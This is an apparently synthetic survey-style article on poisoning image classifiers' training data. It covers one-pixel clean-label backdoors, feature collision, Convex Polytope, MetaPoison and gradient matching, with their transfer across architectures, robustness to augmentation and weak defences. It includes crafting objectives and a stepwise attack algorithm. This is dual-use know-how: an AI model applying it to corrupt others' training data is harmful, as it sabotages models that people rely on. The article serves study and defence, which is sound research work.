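# Data poisoning that transfers between network architectures and survives preprocessing

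## Tampering with training data, and the limits of changing one pixel

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker never touches the model. The person who trains on the altered data works in the usual way and builds in the fault without knowing it. "Victim" can refer to either this person or the resulting network. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the earliest cases to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

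Attackers have many opportunities to tamper with training data, because people who build large datasets mostly take what they can find. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who place altered files on the web for collecting software to pick up, or who send them directly to a service that learns from its users' submissions. *Are You Tampering With My Data?* (Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues, 2018) considers an even simpler route, in which the attacker publishes a large, useful and slightly altered dataset and lets people download it. Changing a single pixel per image was enough to corrupt six different networks, though many ordinary image operations would have undone the change.

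### How an image classifier learns

A colour image is stored as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Many poisoning experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), of which 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the standard larger collection, has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Networks usually receive these images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

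A classifier is a function $F(x,\theta)$ that takes an image $x$ and gives a score for every class. The letter $\theta$ stands for its parameters, typically millions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. Training needs a measure of error, and for image classification this is normally the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score for class $j$, and $y$ is the image's label. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to that label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program takes a small batch of images, computes which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all slightly in those directions, and goes on to the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. People usually hold back some images as a validation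 set to monitor progress, and measure the final accuracy on a separate test set.

The loss is the same whichever part of the image leads the network to the right answer. Suppose every photograph of an airplane, and no other photograph, contains the same odd dot. A network can reach as low a loss by detecting the dot as by detecting wings, and the dot may well be easier to learn. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it makes the training label easy to predict but is absent or misleading in clean test data. Shortcuts occur in datasets by accident, and a poisoner can also add them deliberately.

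### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

How a network responds to a small mark depends partly on its architecture, the fixed arrangement of its layers. Until 2020 nearly all image classifiers were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights that is often 3 by 3, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so the filter can detect the same edge or spot anywhere. Each result depends only on a small window of the image, called its receptive field. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) explains that this window widens from layer to layer but stays centred on the same place. Between the convolutions, pooling layers shrink the grid of results by keeping the largest value in each small window (max pooling) or the average (average pooling).

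A few convolutional network designs recur in the poisoning literature. AlexNet made convolutional networks popular in 2012. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers with small filters. ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to that block's output, which makes much deeper networks trainable, and DenseNet passes the output of every layer to all later layers in the same block. The number in a name such as ResNet-18 is the number of layers.

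*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The network cuts an image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224 image gives 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The layers that follow apply self-attention, in which every patch draws on a weighted mixture of all the others, so any two corners of the image can influence each other from the first of these layers. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring positions by design, but a transformer must learn from data which patches are adjacent. This takes a lot of data. In the paper's experiments, transformers trained on ImageNet alone were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and matched or beat them only after training on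 14 million to 300 million images.

In *One Pixel is All I Need*, Deng and Zhou (2024) showed that transformers and convolutional networks learn different things from the same mark. They trained both to associate a white 4-by-4 square in the bottom right corner with one label, then moved or recoloured the square at test time. Transformers still gave the label when the square was in the same corner of a different patch, and often when it was black. Convolutional networks did so less often, which is a little surprising because their filters respond to a pattern in any position. Deng and Zhou attribute the transformers' behaviour to the first layer, which applies the same weights to every patch.

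### What the attacker may want

A poisoning attack alters the training set, while the better-known evasion attack alters a test image to fool a network that is already trained. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) is an evasion attack, and its success with single pixels gave Alberti and colleagues their idea. Researchers distinguish three goals of poisoning.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the victim's model to misclassify one chosen test image, which stays unaltered. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a luggage-screening system. The attacker wants it to pass a particular suitcase they own as safe, and can alter only a small fraction of the training images. Accuracy on other images hardly changes, so the operators have no sign of the attack before the suitcase arrives.

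A backdoor is a hidden rule that the network learns from poisoned data, and the trigger is the pattern that activates it at test time. *BadNets* (2017) describes an early trigger for handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the clean images were always dark. A backdoor attack takes more work than targeted poisoning because someone must also put the trigger on the test image, but the attacker doesn't have to choose that image in advance. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

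Availability poisoning lowers accuracy on all clean test data. The poisoner may well be the rightful owner of the images. Goldblum and colleagues mention that social media companies could alter users' pictures before publishing them, so that competitors who copy the pictures cannot train useful models on them. Researchers call images altered for this purpose unlearnable examples.

Poisoning is much easier if the attacker can change labels as well as pixels. *BadNets* gave its altered digits false labels, which a network can fit only by responding to the trigger. But a picture of a seven labeled "one" is easy to spot. In clean-label poisoning, the altered images keep their correct labels and still look like what those labels describe, so there is no mismatch to notice. However, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains, the network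 then no longer has to learn the trigger. It can classify a marked airplane correctly by its wings and ignore the mark.

### Poisoning as two nested optimisations

One formula covers all three goals. Let the training set have $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and let $\Delta_i$ be the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to image $x_i$. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{\Delta}\; A\big(\theta(\Delta)\big), \qquad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

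with no entry of any $\Delta_i$ larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, and with $\Delta_i=0$ for all but $P$ of the images.

The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which the victim looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the altered images and their labels. In the left-hand part, the attacker wants the parameters from that training to score well on the attacker's own objective $A$. This is called a bilevel problem because one minimisation is nested inside the other.

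Only $A$ changes with the goal. For targeted poisoning, Geiping and colleagues set it to $L(F(x_t,\theta),y_{adv})$, the loss on the chosen test image $x_t$ with the attacker's preferred label in place of the true one. For availability poisoning, it is the negative of the loss on clean images, because the attacker wants that loss to be high. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) studies this version. For a backdoor with trigger $v$ and label $t$, it is the average of $L(F(x+v,\theta),t)$ over images of other classes. Current surveys still use this formulation. For example, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats general degradation and backdoors as cases of a single bilevel problem.

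The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, usually 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. With a bound of 8, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Such a change is hard to see, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once. The poison budget is the number $P$, or the share $P/N$, of training images that the attacker may alter. Geiping and colleagues usually keep it under 1%, or fewer than 500 images on CIFAR-10.

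The problem is hard to solve because the attacker has to train a network to test each candidate perturbation. To improve the candidate by gradient descent, the attacker also has to trace the effect of each pixel through every step of that training. Muñoz-González and colleagues found a way to run the sequence of updates backwards without storing it, but they still optimised one poisoned sample at a time. Most later attacks replace the inner problem with something that takes less computation. Gradient matching, for example, shapes the poisoned images so that an ordinary training step on them also moves the network towards the attacker's goal.

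More computing power cannot remove a further difficulty, which is that the inner problem in the formula is the victim's training run, and this has not happened yet when the attacker makes the poison. In the setting of Geiping and colleagues, the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not the random starting parameters, the order of the batches, or the data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes made to images during training). NIST calls attacks with such partial knowledge grey-box, those with full knowledge white-box, and those with almost none black-box. Someone who releases a dataset publicly is close to the black-box case, since anyone may train any network on it.

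The attacker usually trains or downloads a surrogate network, computes the perturbation for it, and hopes that the perturbation also works on the victim's network. A perturbation transfers if it works on an architecture other than the one used to compute it. Muñoz-González and colleagues knew of no earlier study of transfer for poisoning, and reported that samples made against one learning algorithm could also harm others.

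### One pixel in every image of a class

Alberti and colleagues' method uses no optimisation, surrogate or gradients, and needs hardly any computing. They picked one pixel position at random and set its blue value to 0 in every training and validation image of one class, A, leaving the labels correct. At test time they made the same change to images of another class, B, but not to images of class A. Judging by the positions of the classes in the published confusion matrices, A was airplane and B was automobile in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, although an explanatory table in the paper shows a frog as class B.

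One value out of 3,072 is about 0.03% of the image. The attack limits only how many values change, so a single change can far exceed the usual bound of 8 or 16. For example, the blue value of a pale pixel may drop from 250 to 0.

Alberti and colleagues, who presented the work at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision, set three conditions for success. Training and validation accuracy should look normal. Networks should mistake images of class B for class A when the pixel is present. They should also fail to recognise class A when the pixel is missing, which would confirm that the pixel caused the effect. They trained six networks for 20 epochs each: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, a small convolutional network of their own (BCNN), and a version of ResNet-18 they rebuilt for 32-by-32 images (SIRRN). They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed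 from the street. The figures give the percentage of class B images that each network got wrong.

| Network | CIFAR-10, original training data | CIFAR-10, tampered | SVHN, original training data | SVHN, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCNN | 28.7 | 87.2 | 12.9 | 91.4 |
| AlexNet | 11.1 | 83.7 | 5.5 | 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | 5.3 | 90.1 | 3.7 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8 | 42.4 | 3.6 | 40.9 |
| SIRRN | 4.7 | 74.1 | 3.9 | 89.5 |
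| DenseNet-121 | 2.6 | 60.7 | 2.6 | 68.1 |

These are large effects for such a crude change. VGG-16's error rate rose from 5.3% to 90.1%, and even that of DenseNet-121, the most accurate of the six on clean data, rose from 2.6% to 60.7%. The tampering was not visible in the training curves. Alberti and colleagues show SIRRN's curves with and without tampering, and the two look alike.

The evidence still has gaps. The percentages count every misclassified image of class B, whatever label the network gave it, so they are an upper limit on the usual attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's chosen label. There is one figure for each combination of network and dataset, with no measure of variation across repeated runs or other pixel positions. All six networks are convolutional, because the vision transformer did not exist yet, so the description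 of the method as "network-agnostic" is based on one family of architectures.

The attack appeared to affect ResNet-18 less than the other networks. On CIFAR-10, its error rate rose only from 23.8% to 42.4%. Alberti and colleagues attribute both its high initial error rate and its apparent resistance to resolution, because the network expects images of 224 by 224 pixels and CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32. The result for SIRRN partly supports this explanation. SIRRN is nearly the same network but doesn't enlarge the images, and its error rate reached 74.1%. On SVHN, however, the ordinary ResNet-18 was as accurate as the other networks before tampering, with an error rate of 3.6%, and the attack still raised it to only 40.9%. The network's general weakness therefore can't fully explain its resistance. Enlarging the images may have made the altered pixel less effective, but no experiment in the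 paper tests this separately.

The main drawback is the amount of data the attacker must alter. Every image of class A carried the altered pixel, and on CIFAR-10 a class is a tenth of the dataset, whereas the setting described above allows under 1%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* counts this as the first clean-label backdoor, but calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker who merely contributes data could corrupt a whole class. It also objects to the third condition. If a network treats the pixel as necessary for "airplane", it fails on ordinary airplanes, and anyone who tests it on clean pictures will find out. Alberti and colleagues concede that a real attacker would not want this property. The validation curves looked normal only because the validation airplanes also had the pixel; a victim with a validation set from elsewhere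 would have seen the accuracy for that class collapse. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, soon showed that a pattern can be sufficient for the attacker's label without being necessary, if only some of the class's images carry it.

### What would undo the change

Alberti and colleagues acknowledged that their attack was fragile and listed what could expose or remove it. A very attentive person can see the pixel in some images, particularly against a plain background such as sky. An attention map, which shows the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's decision, could also reveal the pixel, although one placed in the middle of the object would escape this check. Looking through many images of every class takes time, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, consider it impractical to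 inspect every sample in datasets as large as those now used in deep learning.

Simple image processing damages the attack more than inspection does. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If eight neighbours have blue values around 200 and the altered pixel has 0, the middle value is around 200, so the filter removes the tampering. Averaging over the same nine pixels leaves a ninth of the change at each pixel in the neighbourhood. JPEG compression stores small blocks of the image as rounded wave patterns, and usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, so an isolated change in blue is among the details most likely to be lost. People use these operations to save space or reduce noise, so a victim may defeat the attack without suspecting one.

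Data augmentation that randomly crops and flips the training images also changes the altered pixel's position, making it a less easy shortcut for the network to learn. Alberti and colleagues expected this to limit the attack strongly, but did not measure the effect.

They also expected average pooling inside the network to remove the tampering, but that claim seems too strong. DenseNet-121 normally applies average pooling between its blocks, and it still misclassified 60.7% of the altered images. This is likely because the convolutions before the pooling have already produced a response to the altered pixel, which averaging weakens but does not remove.

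In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a single pixel is one of 50,176, and rough trials on part of ImageNet suggested to Alberti and colleagues that the attack would need more pixels at that size. Deng and Zhou have since reported successful one-pixel attacks on vision transformers at the same resolution, but under conditions much easier for the attacker. Their attacker has full access to the trained network and uses its gradients to choose the pixel's position and value for each test image, which someone who has only released a dataset cannot do.

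Alberti and colleagues called for future algorithms that alter data in a way that "works even better across various network architectures" and that withstand some of these limitations. Their results and their list amount to three requirements. The first is transfer between architectures. The error rate was 90.1% on VGG-16 and 42.4% on ResNet-18, so the attacker's success depends on which network the victim later chooses. The second is robustness to anything that happens to the images between release and training, such as compression, resizing and filtering, and to differences in the training itself, most obviously augmentation. The third is imperceptibility, which means that neither a person looking at the images nor software searching them finds the change, and that accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal it, unless the attack was meant to lower that accuracy.

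These three requirements conflict. A perturbation strong enough to survive JPEG compression is easier to see, and one spread thinly over the whole image to stay under $\varepsilon$ may consist of just the fine detail that compression discards. Transfer is also harder for more sophisticated methods. The single-pixel change didn't depend on a surrogate network, but it had to be applied to a whole class of images to work. An attacker who wants to poison only a fraction of a percent of the training data has to compute the perturbations from a surrogate, and relies on the victim's network being similar enough to it.

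## Targeted poisoning: from matching features to matching gradients

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed several targeted poisoning methods that don't require simulating the victim's whole training run. The earliest use only a trained surrogate network's representations of the images. They work well when the victim builds on an existing network, but mostly fail when the victim trains a new one from random parameters. Later methods imitate the training steps and often succeed even when the victim trains from scratch.

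### Feature collision

The layers of a classifier before the last turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its feature vector $\phi(x)$. The last layer is linear and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. People who have few images often download a network trained on a large collection, freeze every layer except the last, and train that one. This is the simplest form of transfer learning, a term unrelated to the transfer of perturbations between architectures. An attacker who downloads the same network knows $\phi$ exactly.

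Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to exploit this. Suppose the attacker wants the victim's network to classify a certain photograph of a fish, the target $x_t$, as a dog. They take an ordinary picture of a dog, $b$, and compute

$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term moves the picture's features towards those of the fish, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the original dog picture, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that reduces the feature distance and a step that pulls the pixels back towards $b$. The result still looks like a dog and keeps that label, but the last layer receives almost the same input for it as for the fish. Training the last layer to classify the altered picture as a dog therefore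 makes it classify the fish as a dog too.

The experiment used InceptionV3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. Shafahi and colleagues targeted each of 1,099 test images, and the attack succeeded every time. It lowered accuracy on other images by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang (2017) succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Shafahi and colleagues point out that their conditions were unusually favourable. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for only 1,801 training images, so it could fit almost any labels, including the poisoned dog's.

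The attack fails when the victim trains the earlier layers too. Shafahi and colleagues took a small AlexNet already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training all its layers, with one poisoned frog aimed at a target airplane. The two images had nearly identical features before this training. Afterwards, the frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the airplane's stayed close to those of other airplanes. The collision had relied on small flaws in the early filters, and training on the poisoned frog corrected them. When the earlier layers were frozen, the last layer's boundary between the classes had rotated by 23 degrees on average to fit the poisoned image. Here it hardly moved, because the network could change $\phi$ instead.

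The workaround was to blend a faint copy of the target into about 50 different pictures before optimising them. With the target at 30% opacity, the attack made the network mistake a bird for a dog about 60% of the time. The attack succeeded more often on targets that the network was already unsure of, with a rate of 70% for the 50 airplanes it classified with the least confidence, against 53% for random ones. But blending at 30% can change a pixel value by up to 76 levels, far beyond the usual bound of 8 or 16. The victim in these tests also started from a trained network, so the tests do not show that the method works on a network trained from scratch.

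### Surrounding the target

Feature collision has a second weakness, which matters even with frozen layers. Different networks compute different features, so two images that coincide in the surrogate's feature space may not coincide in the victim's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces Convex Polytope, an attack that uses several poisoned images and only requires the target's features to lie somewhere between theirs.

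This is enough because the last layer is linear. Let the target's feature vector be a weighted average of those of $k$ poisoned images:

$$\phi(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\phi(x_p^{(j)}),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j=1$$

For any linear classifier, the score margin between two classes at the target is then the same weighted average of the margins at the poisoned images. If "ship" scores highest at every poisoned image, it also scores highest at the target. For example, take two poisoned ships with features $(0,2)$ and $(4,0)$, and a target frog at $(2,1)$. Each ship is about 2.2 units from the frog, so their features don't collide with the frog's. But any linear classifier that labels both as ships must also label the frog a ship, because it lies halfway between them. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the region the poisoned images enclose (their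 convex polytope), some linear classifier can separate it from them.

The attacker optimises the pictures for $m$ surrogate networks at once:

$$\min\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)-\sum_j c^{(i)}_j\phi^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

No pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The weights $c_j^{(i)}$ may differ between surrogates, so the target can sit in a different part of the polytope in each. Dividing by the size of the target's features stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. Zhu and colleagues also used dropout during crafting, which switches off random units in the surrogates. This gives the attacker many slightly different networks without storing them all.

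In their tests, the victim adapted a trained network to 500 new images, including five poisoned images of ships, and the attacker targeted each of 50 frog images in turn. The 18 surrogates came from six architectures. When the victim trained only the last layer, feature collision never succeeded more than half the time, while Convex Polytope succeeded roughly half the time or more on most networks. When the victim trained every layer, success dropped almost to zero, and it was exactly zero on ResNet-50 even though that architecture was among the surrogates. Applying the objective at several depths of the surrogates, not only at the input to the last layer, raised success above 60% on the architectures used for crafting. GoogLeNet, which was not among the surrogates in this test, remained difficult to attack.

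*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) points out that the optimisation does not push the target any further in once it is barely inside the polytope, so a slight difference in the victim's features can put it outside again. The paper fixes every weight at $1/k$, which places the target at the average of the poisoned images, away from the edge. This also removes the slowest part of the computation, since finding the weights took about 15 of the roughly 17 GPU-hours that Convex Polytope needed to make five images with 18 surrogates. When the victim fine-tuned all layers, Bullseye Polytope was 12 times faster and its success rate was 26.75% higher on average. When the victim trained only the last layer, the success rate was 7.44% higher.

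Bullseye Polytope can also target several photographs of the same object at once. This helps when the attacker cannot control the exact image the model will see, such as a scanner's picture of a smuggler's suitcase. With several target photographs and frozen layers, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of photographs that the attacker had not used. This was over 16% better than crafting against a single photograph, and it required no additional poisoned images.

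### Looking ahead a few training steps

Methods that match features need a $\phi$ to aim at, and a victim who starts from random parameters doesn't have one yet. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the nested problem and simulated a very short stretch of the victim's training. Let $X_p$ be the poisoned images and $L_{adv}$ the loss on the target with the attacker's label. Starting from parameters $\theta_0$, the attacker computes two ordinary training steps and then adjusts the images:

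$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(X_p;\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(X_p;\theta_1)$$

$$X_p\leftarrow X_p-\eta\,\nabla_{X_p}L_{adv}(\theta_2)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, which in practice also includes the clean images. A pixel in $X_p$ affects both training steps and therefore $\theta_2$. The last line backpropagates through both steps and changes the pixel so that the network with parameters $\theta_2$ moves closer to classifying the target as the attacker's class.

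Huang and colleagues simulated only two steps, though they estimate that a complete training run takes roughly 100,000. They cite earlier theory in which the error of such a shortcut shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and argue that a longer simulation would fit the images too closely to one particular run. Overfitting was the main obstacle in practice. Images crafted on a single surrogate worked for the parameters that network had at that moment but failed to influence a new network. To make the images work at any stage of training and from any starting point, they averaged $L_{adv}$ over 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. After every adjustment to the images, each surrogate trained for one more epoch, and any that reached the end of training started again from new random parameters.

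This was the first clean-label attack to succeed on deep networks trained from scratch. The attacker altered 1% of CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8 and a small additional shift in colour, and succeeded 40 to 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. In the same setting, feature collision failed in every trial, whatever the budget.

The images also worked on other architectures. Those made on ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on both VGG-13 and a small convolutional network, but those made on VGG-13 did much worse on ResNet-20. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because VGG-13 has no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs across each batch. They advise attackers to make their images on the architecture that gives the best transfer.

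Because the attacker's objective enters the calculation directly, it can take other forms. Huang and colleagues altered pictures of birds so that a network trained on them would misclassify a different bird as something else. Someone might alter photographs of themselves in the same way to evade face recognition. The attack succeeded in all 20 victim networks, and a version with airplanes succeeded in 95%. It required poisoning the entire class, which was 10% of the dataset.

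The method takes a lot of compute because a surrogate has to process clean and poisoned data for every simulated step. Crafting 500 images for CIFAR-10 took about 6 GPU-hours. Geiping and colleagues equated the work to almost 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, and estimated that the same attack on ImageNet would take over 500 GPU-days.

### Matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues did not need to simulate training steps. If an attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, every training step would include the gradient of $L_{adv}$, and the network would learn the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their gradients point in the same direction as the gradient of $L_{adv}$. Training on those images then has much the same effect as training on the mislabelled target.

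The attacker takes one trained surrogate, keeps its parameters $\theta$ fixed, and minimises

$$B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\big\langle g_t,\;g_p(\Delta)\big\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p(\Delta)\|}$$

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_t,\theta),y_{adv}\big),\qquad g_p(\Delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the target gradient $g_t$ and the summed gradient of the poisoned images, $g_p$. Real gradients have millions of entries, but suppose for illustration that $g_t=(3,4)$ and $g_p=(4,3)$. Their inner product is $3\cdot4+4\cdot3=24$, and both have length 5, so the cosine is $24/25=0.96$ and the loss is $1-0.96=0.04$. If the victim takes a training step of $-0.01\,g_p$, $L_{adv}$ falls by approximately $0.01\times24=0.24$. A step of the same length along the target's own gradient would lower it by about 0.25. If $g_p$ were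 $(4,-3)$, the inner product would be zero and the step would have no effect on $L_{adv}$ to first order.

Doubling $g_p$ to $(8,6)$ leaves the cosine unchanged. Geiping and colleagues chose a measure that ignores the length of gradients because it varies widely during training. When they matched length as well as direction, the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 dropped from 91.25% to 61.25%, although very narrow networks were an exception.

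In outline, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Download or train a surrogate network and fix its parameters.
2. Choose $P$ training images from the class that the attacker wants the target mistaken for, and give each a random perturbation within the bound.
3. Shift, crop and perhaps flip the poisoned images at random, as a victim might, and compute $B$.
4. Adjust the perturbations to reduce $B$, and cut back any value that exceeds $\varepsilon$.
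5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds, starting afresh eight times, and keep the set of images with the lowest $B$.

In each round, the attacker differentiates a gradient with respect to the pixels once, and only for the poisoned images. This gradient covers the parameters of every layer, whereas feature collision targets the output of the layers before the last and fails if training changes those layers.

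Geiping and colleagues also prove when such a step helps the attacker. Suppose the victim trains by plain gradient descent with step sizes $\alpha_k$, and let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between the gradients of $L_{adv}$ and of the training loss $L$ at step $k$. Suppose also that $L_{adv}$ has a lower limit, and that its gradient changes no faster than a constant $C$ times the distance moved. If for some fixed $\kappa<1$

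$$\alpha_k C<\kappa\,\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla L_{adv}(\theta^k)\|}{\|\nabla L(\theta^k)\|}$$

then the step lowers $L_{adv}$. (This is the ratio in their proof; the statement in the main text has it upside down.) If, in addition, $\cos\gamma_k$ stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, the gradient of $L_{adv}$ shrinks to zero. Training then approaches a point where small changes no longer reduce the attacker's loss, although this need not be a point where the loss is low.

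The weak part of the argument is the assumption that alignment lasts throughout training. The attacker creates alignment only at the trained surrogate's parameters, but the victim's network passes through thousands of other parameter settings. The proposition also concerns the gradient of the whole training set, while the attacker controls only the poisoned images, often less than 1% of the set. Geiping and colleagues call lasting alignment their strongest assumption and tested it by measurement. In a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, the average cosine in each epoch stayed positive until the end of training. In one trained on clean data, it became negative after the early epochs. The support for the assumption is therefore empirical, and the measurement did not cover a victim with a different architecture.

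For a fair comparison of objectives, the older ones ran in the same framework, with one surrogate, a 1% budget and victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. *MetaPoison* ran in full with its own 24 surrogates. The figures are percentages of successful trials.

| Objective | Six-layer convolutional network, $\varepsilon=32$ | ResNet-18, $\varepsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.50 | 1.25 |
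| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75 | 3.75 |
| *MetaPoison* | 35.00 | 42.50 |
| Gradient matching | 86.25 | 90.00 |

Matching features works reasonably well in the shallow network but fails badly in the deeper one. This fits what Shafahi and colleagues saw, since a deeper network has more layers that can undo a collision. The *MetaPoison* figure for the small network is not quite comparable, because Geiping and colleagues used a bound of 16 for that run after finding that the method did worse with 32.

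### Augmentation, ImageNet and a commercial service

Geiping and colleagues measured how much random crops and flips weaken their attack, which Alberti and colleagues had not done for theirs. With a bound of 16 and a 1% budget, images crafted without augmentation succeeded every time against a victim who trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time against a victim who used it.

Crafting the images with the same kind of random changes brought the success rate back to 91.25%. The augmentation has to be differentiable, so the algorithm moves the image by a random amount and interpolates between neighbouring pixels. It can then trace how each original pixel contributes to the moved image and adjust that pixel accordingly. This optimises the perturbation for many possible crops instead of one. Eight surrogates without augmentation reached 78.75% and took much more computation. The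 paper's table lists that result for a victim who does not augment, which would make eight surrogates worse than one, so the entry is probably a misprint. All these figures come from ten combinations of target and class, with eight victims each. The 32.5% has a standard error of 12 points, but the recovery is too large to be due to chance.

Gradient matching needs only one trained surrogate, so an attacker can download one and poison ImageNet without training on it. This took less than four GPU-hours. Geiping and colleagues trained one victim per target on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 from scratch. With a perturbation bound of 8 and 0.05% of the training images altered, the attack succeeded on eight targets out of ten. Poisoned images made on one architecture sometimes worked against others on ImageNet too.

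All the poisoned images come from one class. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 images, or 0.1% of the total, so with a budget of 0.05% the attacker altered about half the class. With the 0.1% budget used in many of the other ImageNet tests, they altered practically all of it. The objection to Alberti and colleagues' attack, that it needs a whole class, therefore applies here too. The objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, where 1% of the data is a tenth of a class. Huang and colleagues had already noticed the difficulty and spread their poisoned images over all ten classes of CIFAR-10, which worked 40 to 50% of the time with a total budget of 10%.

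The attack can still work when the victim collects only some of the data. On ImageNet, it succeeded in all five runs when the victim trained on a random half of the images, and in three of five when 70% were missing. It is less effective with several unrelated targets. With a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and about 36% for four.

Both groups also tested their attacks on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on images a customer uploads, where the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training procedure. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisoned dogs made on ResNet-20, and the service's models mistook the target bird for a dog in more than 15% of trials at a budget of 0.5%. Geiping and colleagues uploaded ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned. The attacker's label was among the model's top five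 guesses in all five runs and was the top guess in one, but they had to raise the bound to 32 and tried only one target. Both results show that poisoning can work on an unknown system, but at rates far below those in the laboratory.

Two defences that Geiping and colleagues tried were of little use. One discards images whose features lie unusually far from those of others in their class. In a test with 4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, discarding 500 images removed 248 poisoned ones, when random choice would have removed 200. The other is differentially private training, which limits the influence of individual images by capping the size of gradients and adding noise to them. This weakened the attack, but getting its success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 20%.

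### Tests under common conditions

By 2020, published success rates were hard to compare because each new attack used its own networks, bounds, budgets and targets. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2020) introduced a benchmark that fixes these choices. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker has a 1% budget and a bound of 8, and must use 100 set combinations of target and poisoned class. The attacker crafts the images on ResNet-18, and the benchmark also tests them on VGG11 and MobileNet-V2, a small convolutional network designed for phones.

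The older attacks did badly. Feature collision averaged 1.33% over the three networks, and Convex Polytope 0.67%. Geiping and colleagues then ran gradient matching on the same benchmark, with these success rates in per cent:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 |
| Two of each architecture | 49 | 38 | 35 |

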